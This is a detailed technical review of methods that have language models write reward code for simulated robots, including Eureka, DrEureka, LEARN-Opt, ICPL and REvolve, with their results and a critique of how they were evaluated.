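*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a precursor to Eureka, used the language model more directly, by having GPT-3 judge each episode. The prompt contained descriptions of the task, the user's wishes and the episode, followed by the question of whether the agent had behaved as the user wanted. The agent received a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answered yes and 0 if it answered no. Users could express their wishes through a few examples or, for a well-known concept, a short phrase.

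One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The agent played the second role for a user who might, for instance, want to refuse any offer below 30 per cent. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged the agent's decisions about as accurately as a small model trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the small model did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by an average of 32 per cent.

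In a harder test, agents learned to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. Given three examples with explanations, GPT-3 labelled 90 per cent of negotiations correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the small model. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the right style 80 per cent of the time, close to the 84 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Ten users also chose their own styles and rated the agents from 1 to 5. Agents trained on a user's examples averaged 3.72, and agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed averaged 1.56. The difference shows that the examples had an effect, but agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline.

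A language model that answers yes or no at the end of an episode gives a sparse reward, and it has to judge every episode. Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in advance for the simpler games because queries were expensive. Robot training can take millions of steps, so having the model write a reward program once and letting the simulator run it takes far fewer queries.

### From prompt to program

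Eureka's prompt contains a one-line description of the task, such as making a robot hand spin an object to a target orientation, and the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts this code, which shows the model the names of the available variables. The prompt also asks for a program that returns the total reward and a list of its components.

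For the cube from the earlier sections, such a program might look like this (invented for illustration, with distances in metres):

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, rest_height):
    near = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, cube))
    lift = 5 * clip(cube.z - rest_height, 0, 0.2)
    return near + lift, {"near": near, "lift": lift}
```

The nearness term is 0.37 at a distance of 10 cm and 1 at the cube. The lifting term grows to 1 as the cube rises to 20 cm.

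The first programs often fail to run, which is one reason to ask for 16. If each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is one in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Each working program then trains a policy, and the task score, the F of the reward design problem, picks the winner. For the winner, Eureka compiles what Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. This lists the value of every component at regular points during training, along with the task score, the length of episodes, and the maximum, mean and minimum of each. For the cube, part of it might read:

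```
near:          0.04, 0.55, 0.88, 0.93, 0.94
lift:          0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00
success rate:  0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00
```

The arm learned to approach the cube but not to lift it, because it never lifted the cube while exploring. Under this reward function, lifting would have given a higher total reward than hovering, since the episode here continues after the lift.

The next prompt contains the winning program, its reflection and some general advice. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, the model should bring it into line. A revision for the cube might add a step between approaching and lifting:

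```python
def reward(gripper, left_tip, right_tip, cube, rest_height):
    near = 0.2 * exp(-10 * distance(gripper, cube))
    grasp = exp(-10 * (distance(left_tip, cube)
                       + distance(right_tip, cube)))
    lift = 25 * clip(cube.z - rest_height, 0, 0.2)
    return near + grasp + lift, {"near": near, "grasp": grasp,
                                 "lift": lift}
```

Suppose the cube is 4 cm wide. Closing the fingers from 4 cm to 2 cm from its centre raises the grasp term from 0.45 to 0.67, so the arm is now rewarded for taking hold. Once it holds the cube, any upward movement brings a large reward.

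The model writes 16 such revisions and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in all. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per environment, for a total of 400 programs each. To save space, the prompt contains only the latest winner and its reflection, so the model has no access to attempts from earlier rounds.

### A revision from the paper

In one published example, the task was to spin an object, and the first winning reward had a single term for how closely the object's orientation matched the target. The term's value levelled off early. To make the movement more stable, the model added a penalty for spinning too fast, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row.

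Above a speed of 5, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, so it does not work as the model's explanation describes. It equals exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6. A person can find such an error by reading the code, but the task score did not reveal it. The higher score may be due more to chance than to the revision, since Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search.

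### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered ten simulated robots. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, involved two robot hands that had to open doors, stack blocks or throw objects to each other. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with three alternatives:

- The benchmarks' handwritten reference rewards.
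- The task score itself, used directly as the reward. On the Dexterity tasks this is a sparse reward for success.
- L2R, an earlier method in which one language model fills in a template describing the desired motion and another turns it into calls to ready-made reward functions.

According to the paper, Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83 per cent of tasks. That figure appears to count ties as wins, because Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83 per cent.

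The paper also reports an average improvement of 52 per cent, on a scale that puts different tasks on the same footing:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each name stands for the task score reached with that reward, and "Sparse" means training on the task score directly. If Sparse reaches 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, Eureka's result is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 1.5, where the human reward would get 1. A few tasks gave extreme values, so the team limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This keeps one very high result from dominating the average, but it also counts any result worse than Sparse as zero.

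L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complex ones, although its ready-made functions included parts of the human-written rewards. L2R had no rounds of revision, but it did worse than even Eureka's first round, when both had tried the same number of programs.

Eureka did better with two rounds of 16 programs than with one round of 32, so revising helped more than extra first attempts. When the feedback contained only the task score, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, and the loss was greatest for robots with many joints.

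The comparison with human experts was not entirely even. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's results come from the best of five searches, and each search selected programs by the same score later used to compare Eureka with the humans. The human designers also seem to have worked by trial and error, since their code contains disabled lines, but nobody knows how many versions they tried or whether they were aiming for the highest score.

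Eureka used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores are out of date. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has since compared Eureka with newer methods under matched conditions. Repeating the original test with a current model would raise a new problem, because that model may have seen all of the benchmarks' reward code in training. GPT-4 had probably seen little of it, since the benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when its training data ended.

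### Rewards unlike the human ones

To check whether Eureka was just rediscovering the human rewards, Ma and colleagues computed both rewards for each step of the agents' training and measured the correlation. The correlation was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's reward led to much better scores. The team suggests that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

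For opening a cabinet drawer, a Eureka reward with a correlation of −0.30 reached a normalised score of 11.98. It has two terms for gripping the handle, each worth at most 1, and a third equal to exp(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success. An arm that hovers at the handle therefore misses almost all of the available reward. A human designer could have thought of this, but it is a sensible way to discourage hovering, which is a familiar problem.

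Another example, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, looks more like an accident. It is meant to reward a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. Simulators represent an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. Yet at the target, the reward's rotation term is 1 with one set of signs and 1.65 with the other. It is also 1 when the object is half a turn away from the target. The policy trained with this reward still outscored the one trained with the human-written reward, so a high score does not prove that a reward makes sense.

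Two rewards can also be weakly correlated step by step and still favour the same behaviour, because potential-based shaping can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

### People in the loop

Ma and colleagues tested two ways for people to contribute. The first was to start the search from a human-written reward instead of the model's own first attempt. On the Dexterity tasks they selected, this outperformed both the human reward and ordinary Eureka, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

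The clearest case is a task in which one hand holds a kettle, the other holds a bucket, and the kettle's spout has to reach the bucket. Training with the human-written reward gave a success rate of 11 per cent, and one round of revision raised it to 91 per cent. The human-written reward penalised the distance between each hand and its object. Once both hands were close, it added 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance in metres from spout to bucket. This term was negative when the spout was more than 25 cm away, so the robot lost reward by getting both hands into place. During training, the left hand mostly stayed just outside the required distance. The revised reward used the same variables but changed the term to 1 − d, which is positive up to a metre, and gave it five times the weight.

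In the second experiment, a person's written comments replaced both the task score and the automatic reflection. The model wrote one reward per round for a simulated humanoid learning to run. The first reward was for speed and produced what the person called a "forward squat jump". After the model added terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, the robot moved in a low "duck walk". After another revision, it hopped on one foot. The term for alternating legs may have contributed, because it rewarded the difference between two joint readings at each moment, which a robot can produce by holding a lopsided pose. The next reward addressed the hopping but left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back.

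The team kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would require no expertise. But the last one concerns a missing line of code, which somebody had to notice by reading the program. Text2Reward, another method from that period, also has people steer reward code through comments.

Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with comments and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best reward for speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower. The task score was forward speed, so in this case the score and human judgment disagreed. All the students judged the same pair of robots, so the result is weak evidence of how often comments would help.

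### When the score leaves something out

The main objection to Eureka is that it needs a score that can be trusted to pick the better policy, and such a score is hardest to write when the intention is hard to measure. A designer who can't express "run naturally" as a reward will struggle to express it as a score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *REvolve* (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025) lists the need for a score as a difference between Eureka and its own method.

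Selecting rewards by task score can also favour rewards that ignore what the score doesn't measure. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) wanted to move policies from simulation to real robots. They point out that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Penalising such behaviour lowers the score, so Eureka tends to select rewards without safety terms. Adding penalties afterwards is awkward because a penalty that is too large can make the robot overcautious.

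DrEureka adds an instruction to the prompt for the language model to include reward terms for stability, smoothness and similar qualities from the start, so that it can balance them against the rest of the reward. The language model also chooses ranges for friction, motor strength and other physical properties. The simulator varies these properties at random within those ranges during training so that the policy can cope with the real world.

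The team tested this on a four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. With plain Eureka's policy, the robot did not move. DrEureka's policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, and a human-designed setup reached 1.32. Most of DrEureka's advantage over Eureka seems to come from the reward, because a policy trained on DrEureka's reward without variation in the physics still reached 1.21 metres per second.

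The safety instruction changes what the model writes, but the winner is still the program with the highest simulation score. If one of the 16 programs penalizes motor strain weakly and another penalizes it strongly, the first may well score higher and win. The instruction also covers only the qualities its writer thought to mention.

### Letting the model write the score

A more radical answer is to have the language model work out the score too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that receives only a written description of the robot and the task. A language model writes candidate rewards, much as in Eureka. In a separate step, a language model proposes a measure of success, writes a program that computes it from recorded behaviour, and writes another that ranks the candidates. The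 system runs this step three times to produce three evaluators, which vote on the best candidate in every round.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with a newer version of Eureka on five tasks, using a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano. They ran each method ten times and graded the final rewards with measures they had written. Eureka could use these measures during its search, but LEARN-Opt could not. The table shows results from training runs with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

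| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
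| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Opening a drawer: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

LEARN-Opt's best reward beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, though many of the differences could be due to chance. The average reward from either method was worse than the original human-written one on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result.

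Following that advice requires the missing score. The three evaluators choose among candidates within one run, but the researchers used their own measures to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such measures would not know which run to keep and could expect a result closer to the average.

LEARN-Opt normally searches without the researchers' measures, and giving it those measures during the search improved its results on two tasks. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. In the hovering task, the average distance from the target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and drawer results barely changed, and the pole-balancing average got worse.

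The rewards also tended to work better with the seed used in the search than with others, a form of the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in human designers. LEARN-Opt's best drawer reward kept the drawer open 82 per cent of the time with that seed but only 52 per cent with new ones.

All five tasks have goals that are easy to measure. The ant is told to run forward as fast as possible, which is almost a definition of the score, and the description of the pole-balancing task defines upright as an angle of zero. A language model can turn such statements into a measurement fairly easily. None of the tasks had a goal like the humanoid's natural running style, for which Ma and colleagues had to rely on a person's comments.

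## ICPL: a reward search guided by 49 human comparisons

In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) keeps most of Eureka's loop but replaces the task score with human judgment. A person watches videos of the policies and picks the best one. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan et al., 2026) reports good results with 49 human comparisons per search, while methods that train a reward model can need thousands.

"In-context" refers to a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. ICPL puts the person's choices in the prompt instead of training a reward model, and the language model infers from them how to change the reward code.

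### From six videos to the next prompt

In each round, the language model writes six reward programs, replacing any that fail to run until all six work. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on each program, and the simulator produces a video of each policy. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. After five rounds, the person chooses the overall winner from the best videos of each round.

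From the second round on, the prompt contains three kinds of information:

- The code of the best and worst programs from the latest round, with the values of their reward components during training.
- Reward traces, which are the same component values for the winners of earlier rounds.
- An account of how each winner's code differed from the previous winner's, written by another language model.

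The prompt tells the model to modify the good program and not to build on the bad one. It also repeats much of Eureka's advice. Unlike Eureka's prompt, it includes an experience summary, in which older winners appear as traces and descriptions instead of code.

Suppose the first winning program for the cube task rewarded nearness and lifting, and the second also rewarded closing the fingers. The next prompt would describe the added grasp term and include both sets of traces. If the lifting term stayed at zero under the first program and rose under the second, the model could infer without a task score that the grasp term had helped.

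### Counting the comparisons

Yu and colleagues count one query each time a person compares two videos. To find the best of six, a person can compare two, keep the better one and compare it with the next, which takes five comparisons. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. With K programs per round and N rounds, the formula is

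Q = 2N(K − 1) − 1

The volunteers watched six videos at a time and entered the numbers of the best and worst, so a full search recorded 11 choices rather than answers to 49 separate questions. Finding the worst video accounts for 20 of the 49 comparisons, and the last four of those serve no purpose because no prompt follows the fifth round.

The search is also slow despite the low query count, because the person has to wait for six complete training runs before each choice. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in the *ICPL* preprint that this wait is several hours per round and that each human experiment takes two to three days.

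### The cost of learning a reward model

The team compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduces the number of comparisons in two ways. Its agent explores before asking for any comparisons, earning reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that people have something to judge from the start. The agent also reuses its past experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes.

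The third method, SURF, extends PEBBLE with pairs of trajectories that nobody has judged. When the reward model predicts with high confidence which of the two is better, SURF treats that prediction as a human answer.

In their own tests with simulated answers on three walking and running tasks, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 400 to 1,400 comparisons and PrefPPO 1,400 to 2,100. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PrefPPO did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward.

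Lee and colleagues used far fewer comparisons with real people. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged one to wave a leg with 200, each in at most an hour of human time. A two-legged robot trained on a benchmark's handwritten reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but after 200 comparisons it walked on both. The researchers did all the judging themselves and gave no scores for the new movements, but these examples show that a reward model can sometimes work with about as many comparisons as ICPL.

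### Nine tasks with simulated preferences

Yu and colleagues tested ICPL on the nine Isaac Gym tasks from the Eureka paper, using a program instead of a person to give the feedback. For ICPL, the program picked the policies with the highest and lowest task scores, but the language model never received the scores. For the other methods, the program chose whichever trajectory had the higher return under the shaped reference reward.

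All methods scored 499 on the two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball. On the other seven, ICPL beat all three reward-model methods at every budget from 49 to 15,000 comparisons. The table shows two of these seven: Ant, in which a four-legged robot runs forward, and ShadowHand, in which a robot hand turns an object to a series of target orientations.

| Method | Ant: 49 comparisons | Ant: 1,500 | Ant: 15,000 | ShadowHand: 49 comparisons | ShadowHand: 1,500 | ShadowHand: 15,000 |
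|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO | 0.74 | 4.46 | 4.63 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PEBBLE | 5.99 | 9.36 | 8.54 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SURF | 0.87 | 7.92 | 7.86 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| ICPL | 12.04 | – | – | 13.23 | – | – |

The paper concludes that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30, which is roughly 1,500 divided by 49.

But much of this advantage comes from the language model rather than from how ICPL uses preferences. As a control, the team had GPT-4 write 30 programs without feedback and kept the best one. This "open-loop" control scored 9.35 on Ant, about the same as PEBBLE's best result, and 9.48 on ShadowHand, about 30 times the best result of any reward-model method. Feedback raised these scores to 12.04 and 13.23. GPT-4 can read in the source code which variable holds the object's orientation, whereas a reward model has to learn from comparisons that orientation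 matters.

It isn't clear that the reward models lacked comparisons on ShadowHand, since PEBBLE did no better with 15,000 than with 49. The set-up may have held them back. Because episodes varied in length, the team trained the reward models on whole episodes instead of short clips, so each comparison had to cover many steps. The team had tried cutting the episodes into segments, but that did not work. It also left out the part of SURF that alters trajectories to create extra training data.

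The scoring favours ICPL too. Each ICPL score is the highest from 150 training runs (six programs in each of five rounds, across five searches), while each reward-model score is the highest from five. If all the runs came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of five about 1.2. Yu and colleagues reply that the measure is meant to reflect the strongest candidate, and that ICPL still beats the other methods when they average its scores over all rounds. Taking the best of more runs can't explain the gap on ShadowHand, because the reward-model scores there had standard deviations of 0.05 or less.

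Eureka, limited to six working programs per round, scored 10.86 on Ant and 11.53 on ShadowHand. Of the seven harder tasks, ICPL did better on four and Eureka on two, with one tie. All the differences were smaller than ICPL's standard deviation. The paper calls it surprising that ICPL did as well as a method with access to the task score, but the simulated person in this experiment chose the winners by that same score. The result therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the score in its prompt, since the search still used it.

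### Removing parts of the prompt

The team tested whether the extra information in the prompt helps by removing it piece by piece. The table shows the best score from five searches, with the standard deviation across searches in brackets. The score for opening a cabinet is the share of robots that opened it far enough.

| Information in the prompt | Ant | Humanoid running | ShadowHand | Opening a cabinet |
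|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.04 (1.69) | 9.23 (0.93) | 13.23 (1.88) | 1.00 (0.24) |
| No reward traces | 10.50 (0.45) | 8.34 (0.60) | 10.77 (2.30) | 1.00 (0.25) |
| No traces or differences | 10.53 (0.39) | 9.42 (2.10) | 11.63 (1.25) | 1.00 (0.18) |
| No traces, differences or worst program | 11.97 (0.71) | 8.21 (2.88) | 13.66 (1.83) | 0.51 (0.06) |
| No feedback | 9.35 (2.34) | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.48 (2.44) | 1.00 (0.22) |

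Yu and colleagues conclude that the traces are important because the full version was among the top two on eight of the nine tasks. The evidence for each separate part is weaker than this result suggests. The version with only the best program and its component values did about as well as the full version on Ant and slightly better on ShadowHand, and clearly failed only on the cabinet task. Removing the traces lowered most scores, but also removing the differences raised many of them again, which is hard to explain if both parts help.

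Of the three parts removed from the feedback, the worst program takes the most work from the person, who makes 20 of the 49 comparisons to identify it. Removing it after the traces and differences raised the score on four of the harder tasks and lowered it on three. If it adds nothing, a search would need only 29 comparisons.

Experience summaries may still be useful in general. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists summarised feedback as one of four design choices, out of 30, that clearly helped other methods.

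The evidence that feedback as a whole helps is stronger. On Ant and ShadowHand, the average score rose over the rounds, although the team chose these two tasks because they had shown ICPL's largest improvements over the open-loop version.

### Trials with people

A simulated person never makes a mistake, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unable to rank two videos, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They defend the simulation as an easy first test, since a method that failed it would be unlikely to work with people.

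The team then recruited seven volunteers on campus who had no experience with the tasks. Five worked on Isaac Gym tasks and two on a new jumping task. The team left out three of the nine original tasks, which GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out Anymal, in which a robot dog follows randomly chosen speed commands, because people could not tell from a video whether the robot was following them.

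| Task | No feedback | Human choices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: minus the distance from the target | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.018 (0.29) | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 11.14 (0.37) | 19.2% |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 (1.63) | 8.39 (0.53) | 1.0% |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 10.74 (0.92) | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand, another robot hand | 23.88 (7.91) | 24.13 (6.52) | 1.1% |

The paper reports an average gain of 18.4 per cent, but the five figures average 18.0 per cent. More importantly, most of that average comes from the Quadcopter, and the other four tasks average only 8.7 per cent. The Quadcopter's distance from the target fell by 0.023, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. The percentage is large because the best open-loop result was already close to zero.

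The Ant result is the best evidence that human feedback helps. The five searches had a best score of 11.14 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so even the lowest score must have been close to 10, above the best open-loop score of 9.35. No other task supports such a firm conclusion.

Even this comparison is flawed, because the open-loop scores come from the ablation, which used GPT-4, while the volunteers worked with the newer GPT-4o. Some of the gain may therefore come from the better model.

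The volunteers chose the final policy within each search, but the researchers used the task score to pick the best of the five searches. LEARN-Opt has the same problem. The preprint's appendix is also unclear about which volunteers worked on which tasks, because it describes each volunteer both as having a specific task and as doing one experiment on each of all five tasks. If each task had only one volunteer, its result depends on one person's judgment.

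### A wrong choice and a reversed penalty

In one humanoid search described in the preprint, the volunteer twice picked the second-best policy. In the first round, the six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly rejected the two robots that mostly spun around and saw that two others were slow. But the two fastest ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer judged their speed by how soon they left the frame. The robot that scored 4.52 seemed faster, so its program became the good example.

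The policies chosen over the five rounds scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The search recovered from one wrong choice, perhaps because the second-best program was still a reasonable starting point.

The chosen programs contain an error that the videos could not reveal. They are supposed to penalise large forces, extreme joint angles and large actions. The force term is exp(−force), with some scaling, and the program subtracts it from the reward. That term is 1 when the robot uses no force and close to zero when it uses a lot, so the robot loses the most reward for using no force. The other two penalties have the same fault.

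The penalty terms have little effect in practice, since each can change the reward by at most 0.02. GPT-4o's comments in the third program describe changes meant to make the penalties effective, but it only adjusted their scale and weight and never corrected the sign. The appendix still describes these terms as making the robot's movements smoother and more controlled.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to judge from video. They suggest combining human preferences with partial measurements, and letting people explain their choices in writing. They also acknowledge that few people took part and that the method depends on variety among the first six programs. If all six produce similar behaviour, the person has little to choose from.

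### A jump like a person's

The last task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", for which the team had no score. The most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the robot raises one leg and pushes off with the other. This jump would satisfy a score based only on whether the robot left the ground.

In the first round of the successful trial, the volunteer rejected a leg-lift jump that got the robot off the ground and chose a robot that never took off but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. A person could thus choose a worse jump because it looked more promising, whereas a score for height would have favored the leg lift. The sixth round brings the number of comparisons to 59.

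Twenty other volunteers watched the ICPL jump and an open-loop jump in random order, and 17 preferred the ICPL one. The open-loop jump was a strong baseline, since a volunteer had picked it as the best result of five searches with 36 programs each. But everyone judged the same two videos, so this vote has the same weakness as the one on Eureka's running humanoid.

It is hard to tell from the published code what the preferences changed. Yu and colleagues argue that feedback not only selects among policies but also reshapes the reward into a richer objective. In a search on a simulated running task, the fifth program added a term for staying upright. In the jump trial, however, all six programs have the same four terms: moving upwards, not moving sideways, keeping contact forces low and keeping the knees and ankles near their neutral position. The revisions mostly change how sharply each term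 responds.

None of these terms rewards the robot for using both legs together, and the last one discourages bending them. In the final program, that last term is worth 1 when the joints are in their neutral position, but only 0.007 when they are 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away on average. The volunteer may therefore have found a good jump partly by choosing among the different policies that similar rewards happened to produce. Training several new policies on the final program would show how much of the jump comes from the reward.

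## REvolve and Text2Reward: human rankings and written comments

ICPL's volunteers could pick the best and worst videos but had no way to explain their choices. In REvolve, by Hazra and Sygkounas, people compare videos of trained policies two at a time and also mark what was good or bad about each. The comparisons determine which reward programs are kept, and the remarks go into the prompt GPT-4 uses to write new ones. Text2Reward, an earlier method, uses no comparisons and has a person type what went wrong.

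### A population of reward programs

Eureka builds each round on the best reward program from the latest round and drops the rest. Hazra and Sygkounas argue that this can make a search settle too early. For example, a car trained on the fifth-best program might have the smoothest steering, but that program's steering term would be lost. REvolve therefore keeps many programs and changes them through operations modelled on biological evolution.

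GPT-4 first writes 16 programs, which the method distributes at random among 13 separate populations, or islands. Each later program comes from one of two operations, with equal probability:

- Mutation: GPT-4 receives one program and changes a single reward term.
- Crossover: GPT-4 receives two programs from the same island and combines their best terms.

The prompt also contains the parent programs' ratings, people's comments on them and the values of their reward terms during training. Programs with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. A new program stays if its rating is at least the average for its island, and programs occasionally move between islands. Seven generations of 16 programs make 112 in total.

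With 16 programs spread over 13 islands, only four or five islands on average would start with the two programs that crossover needs. Even so, in the driving experiment the search did best with both crossover and mutation, second best with crossover alone and worst with mutation alone.

### From comparisons to Elo ratings

In each generation, ten people each watched 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better one or declared a tie. REvolve turns these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every program starts at 1500. If programs A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected score of A against B is

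E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is

σ_A + 32 · (f − E_A)

where f is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. The number 32 is the step size, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Two candidates, A and B, both rated 1500, each have an expected score of 0.5. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1516, while B falls to 1484. In a rematch, A's expected score would be 0.55, so it would gain 14.5 points for a win and lose 17.5 for a loss.

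The expected score is the Bradley–Terry probability on another scale. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by exp(G_A) gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

Since 10^x equals exp(2.303x), the two formulas are identical if G = 2.303σ/400, or about σ/174. A gap of 174 Elo points therefore equals a difference of 1 between Bradley–Terry scores, and both give a probability of 0.73.

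The procedures differ in that Elo handles the results one at a time, so their order matters. If A wins the first comparison and loses the rematch, A ends at 1498.5 and B at 1501.5, although each has won once. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to both results together would give A and B equal scores.

Elo also rates only policies that people have watched, whereas a reward model can score new trajectories by itself. Because REvolve uses Elo instead of training a reward model, it needs new comparisons in every generation, 1,400 in all. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots on half as many comparisons, and ICPL needed far fewer still. Hazra and Sygkounas call 1,400 a small number, but they contrast it with the 650,000 clips used to train a video classifier, which is a poor benchmark. REvolve improves on a reward model more by producing readable code than by saving human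 effort.

### Driving, running and opening a door

Hazra and Sygkounas tested REvolve on a simulated car, a humanoid that had to run and a robot hand that had to open a door. They compared it with expert-written rewards and with a version of Eureka that received the same kind of human feedback. They also ran "Auto" versions of REvolve and Eureka, which replaced human feedback with a handwritten task score and training statistics. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so each result comes from only two runs.

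The team first graded every method by the handwritten scores. REvolve with human feedback beat the other automated methods and the expert rewards on all three tasks. Its best driving reward scored 0.84, against 0.81 for REvolve Auto. Its best humanoid ran at an average speed of 5.67, against 4.71, and its best robot hand scored 0.81, against 0.64.

This is surprising because REvolve Auto selected its programs by these scores, while the people chose the behaviour they preferred. One explanation is that the written comments helped GPT-4 write better revisions. Hazra and Sygkounas point out that the automatic feedback was sparse for the humanoid and the hand, where it covered little more than speed or the number of steps to success. With two runs per method, chance could explain the small gap in driving.

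New evaluators then compared the best policies from each method. For driving, the comparison also included a human expert driving in the simulator. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings.

| Method | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
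| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's about 61 per cent of the time and its running about 54 per cent of the time. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratings. A single comparison between two equally rated candidates moves their ratings 32 points apart, so the 29-point gap between REvolve and Eureka in running and the 11-point gap between the human driver and REvolve mean very little. The gap of nearly 180 points between REvolve and the expert-written rewards is more convincing.

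Eureka also had human feedback, so its worse results must come from chance or from the way it searches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some support for the second explanation, because REvolve was the strongest of the six published methods it compared, even when benchmark scores replaced human feedback.

### New roads

REvolve tested whether the best driving reward would work elsewhere by using it to train new policies from scratch in two other environments. The first had marked lanes and a different landscape but similar traffic. The second had more traffic, with several moving cars. An episode ended early if the car crashed or broke the speed limits.

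| Steps driven, on average | New landscape (1,500 possible) | Heavier traffic (1,000 possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 |
| Expert-written reward | 710 | 71 |

REvolve's reward carried over fairly well to the new landscape. In traffic it again beat the other rewards, but its car managed only 135 steps. The handwritten score hardly reflects this failure. REvolve scores 0.68 and the human driver 0.75, apparently because the score measures how well the car drives while the episode lasts.

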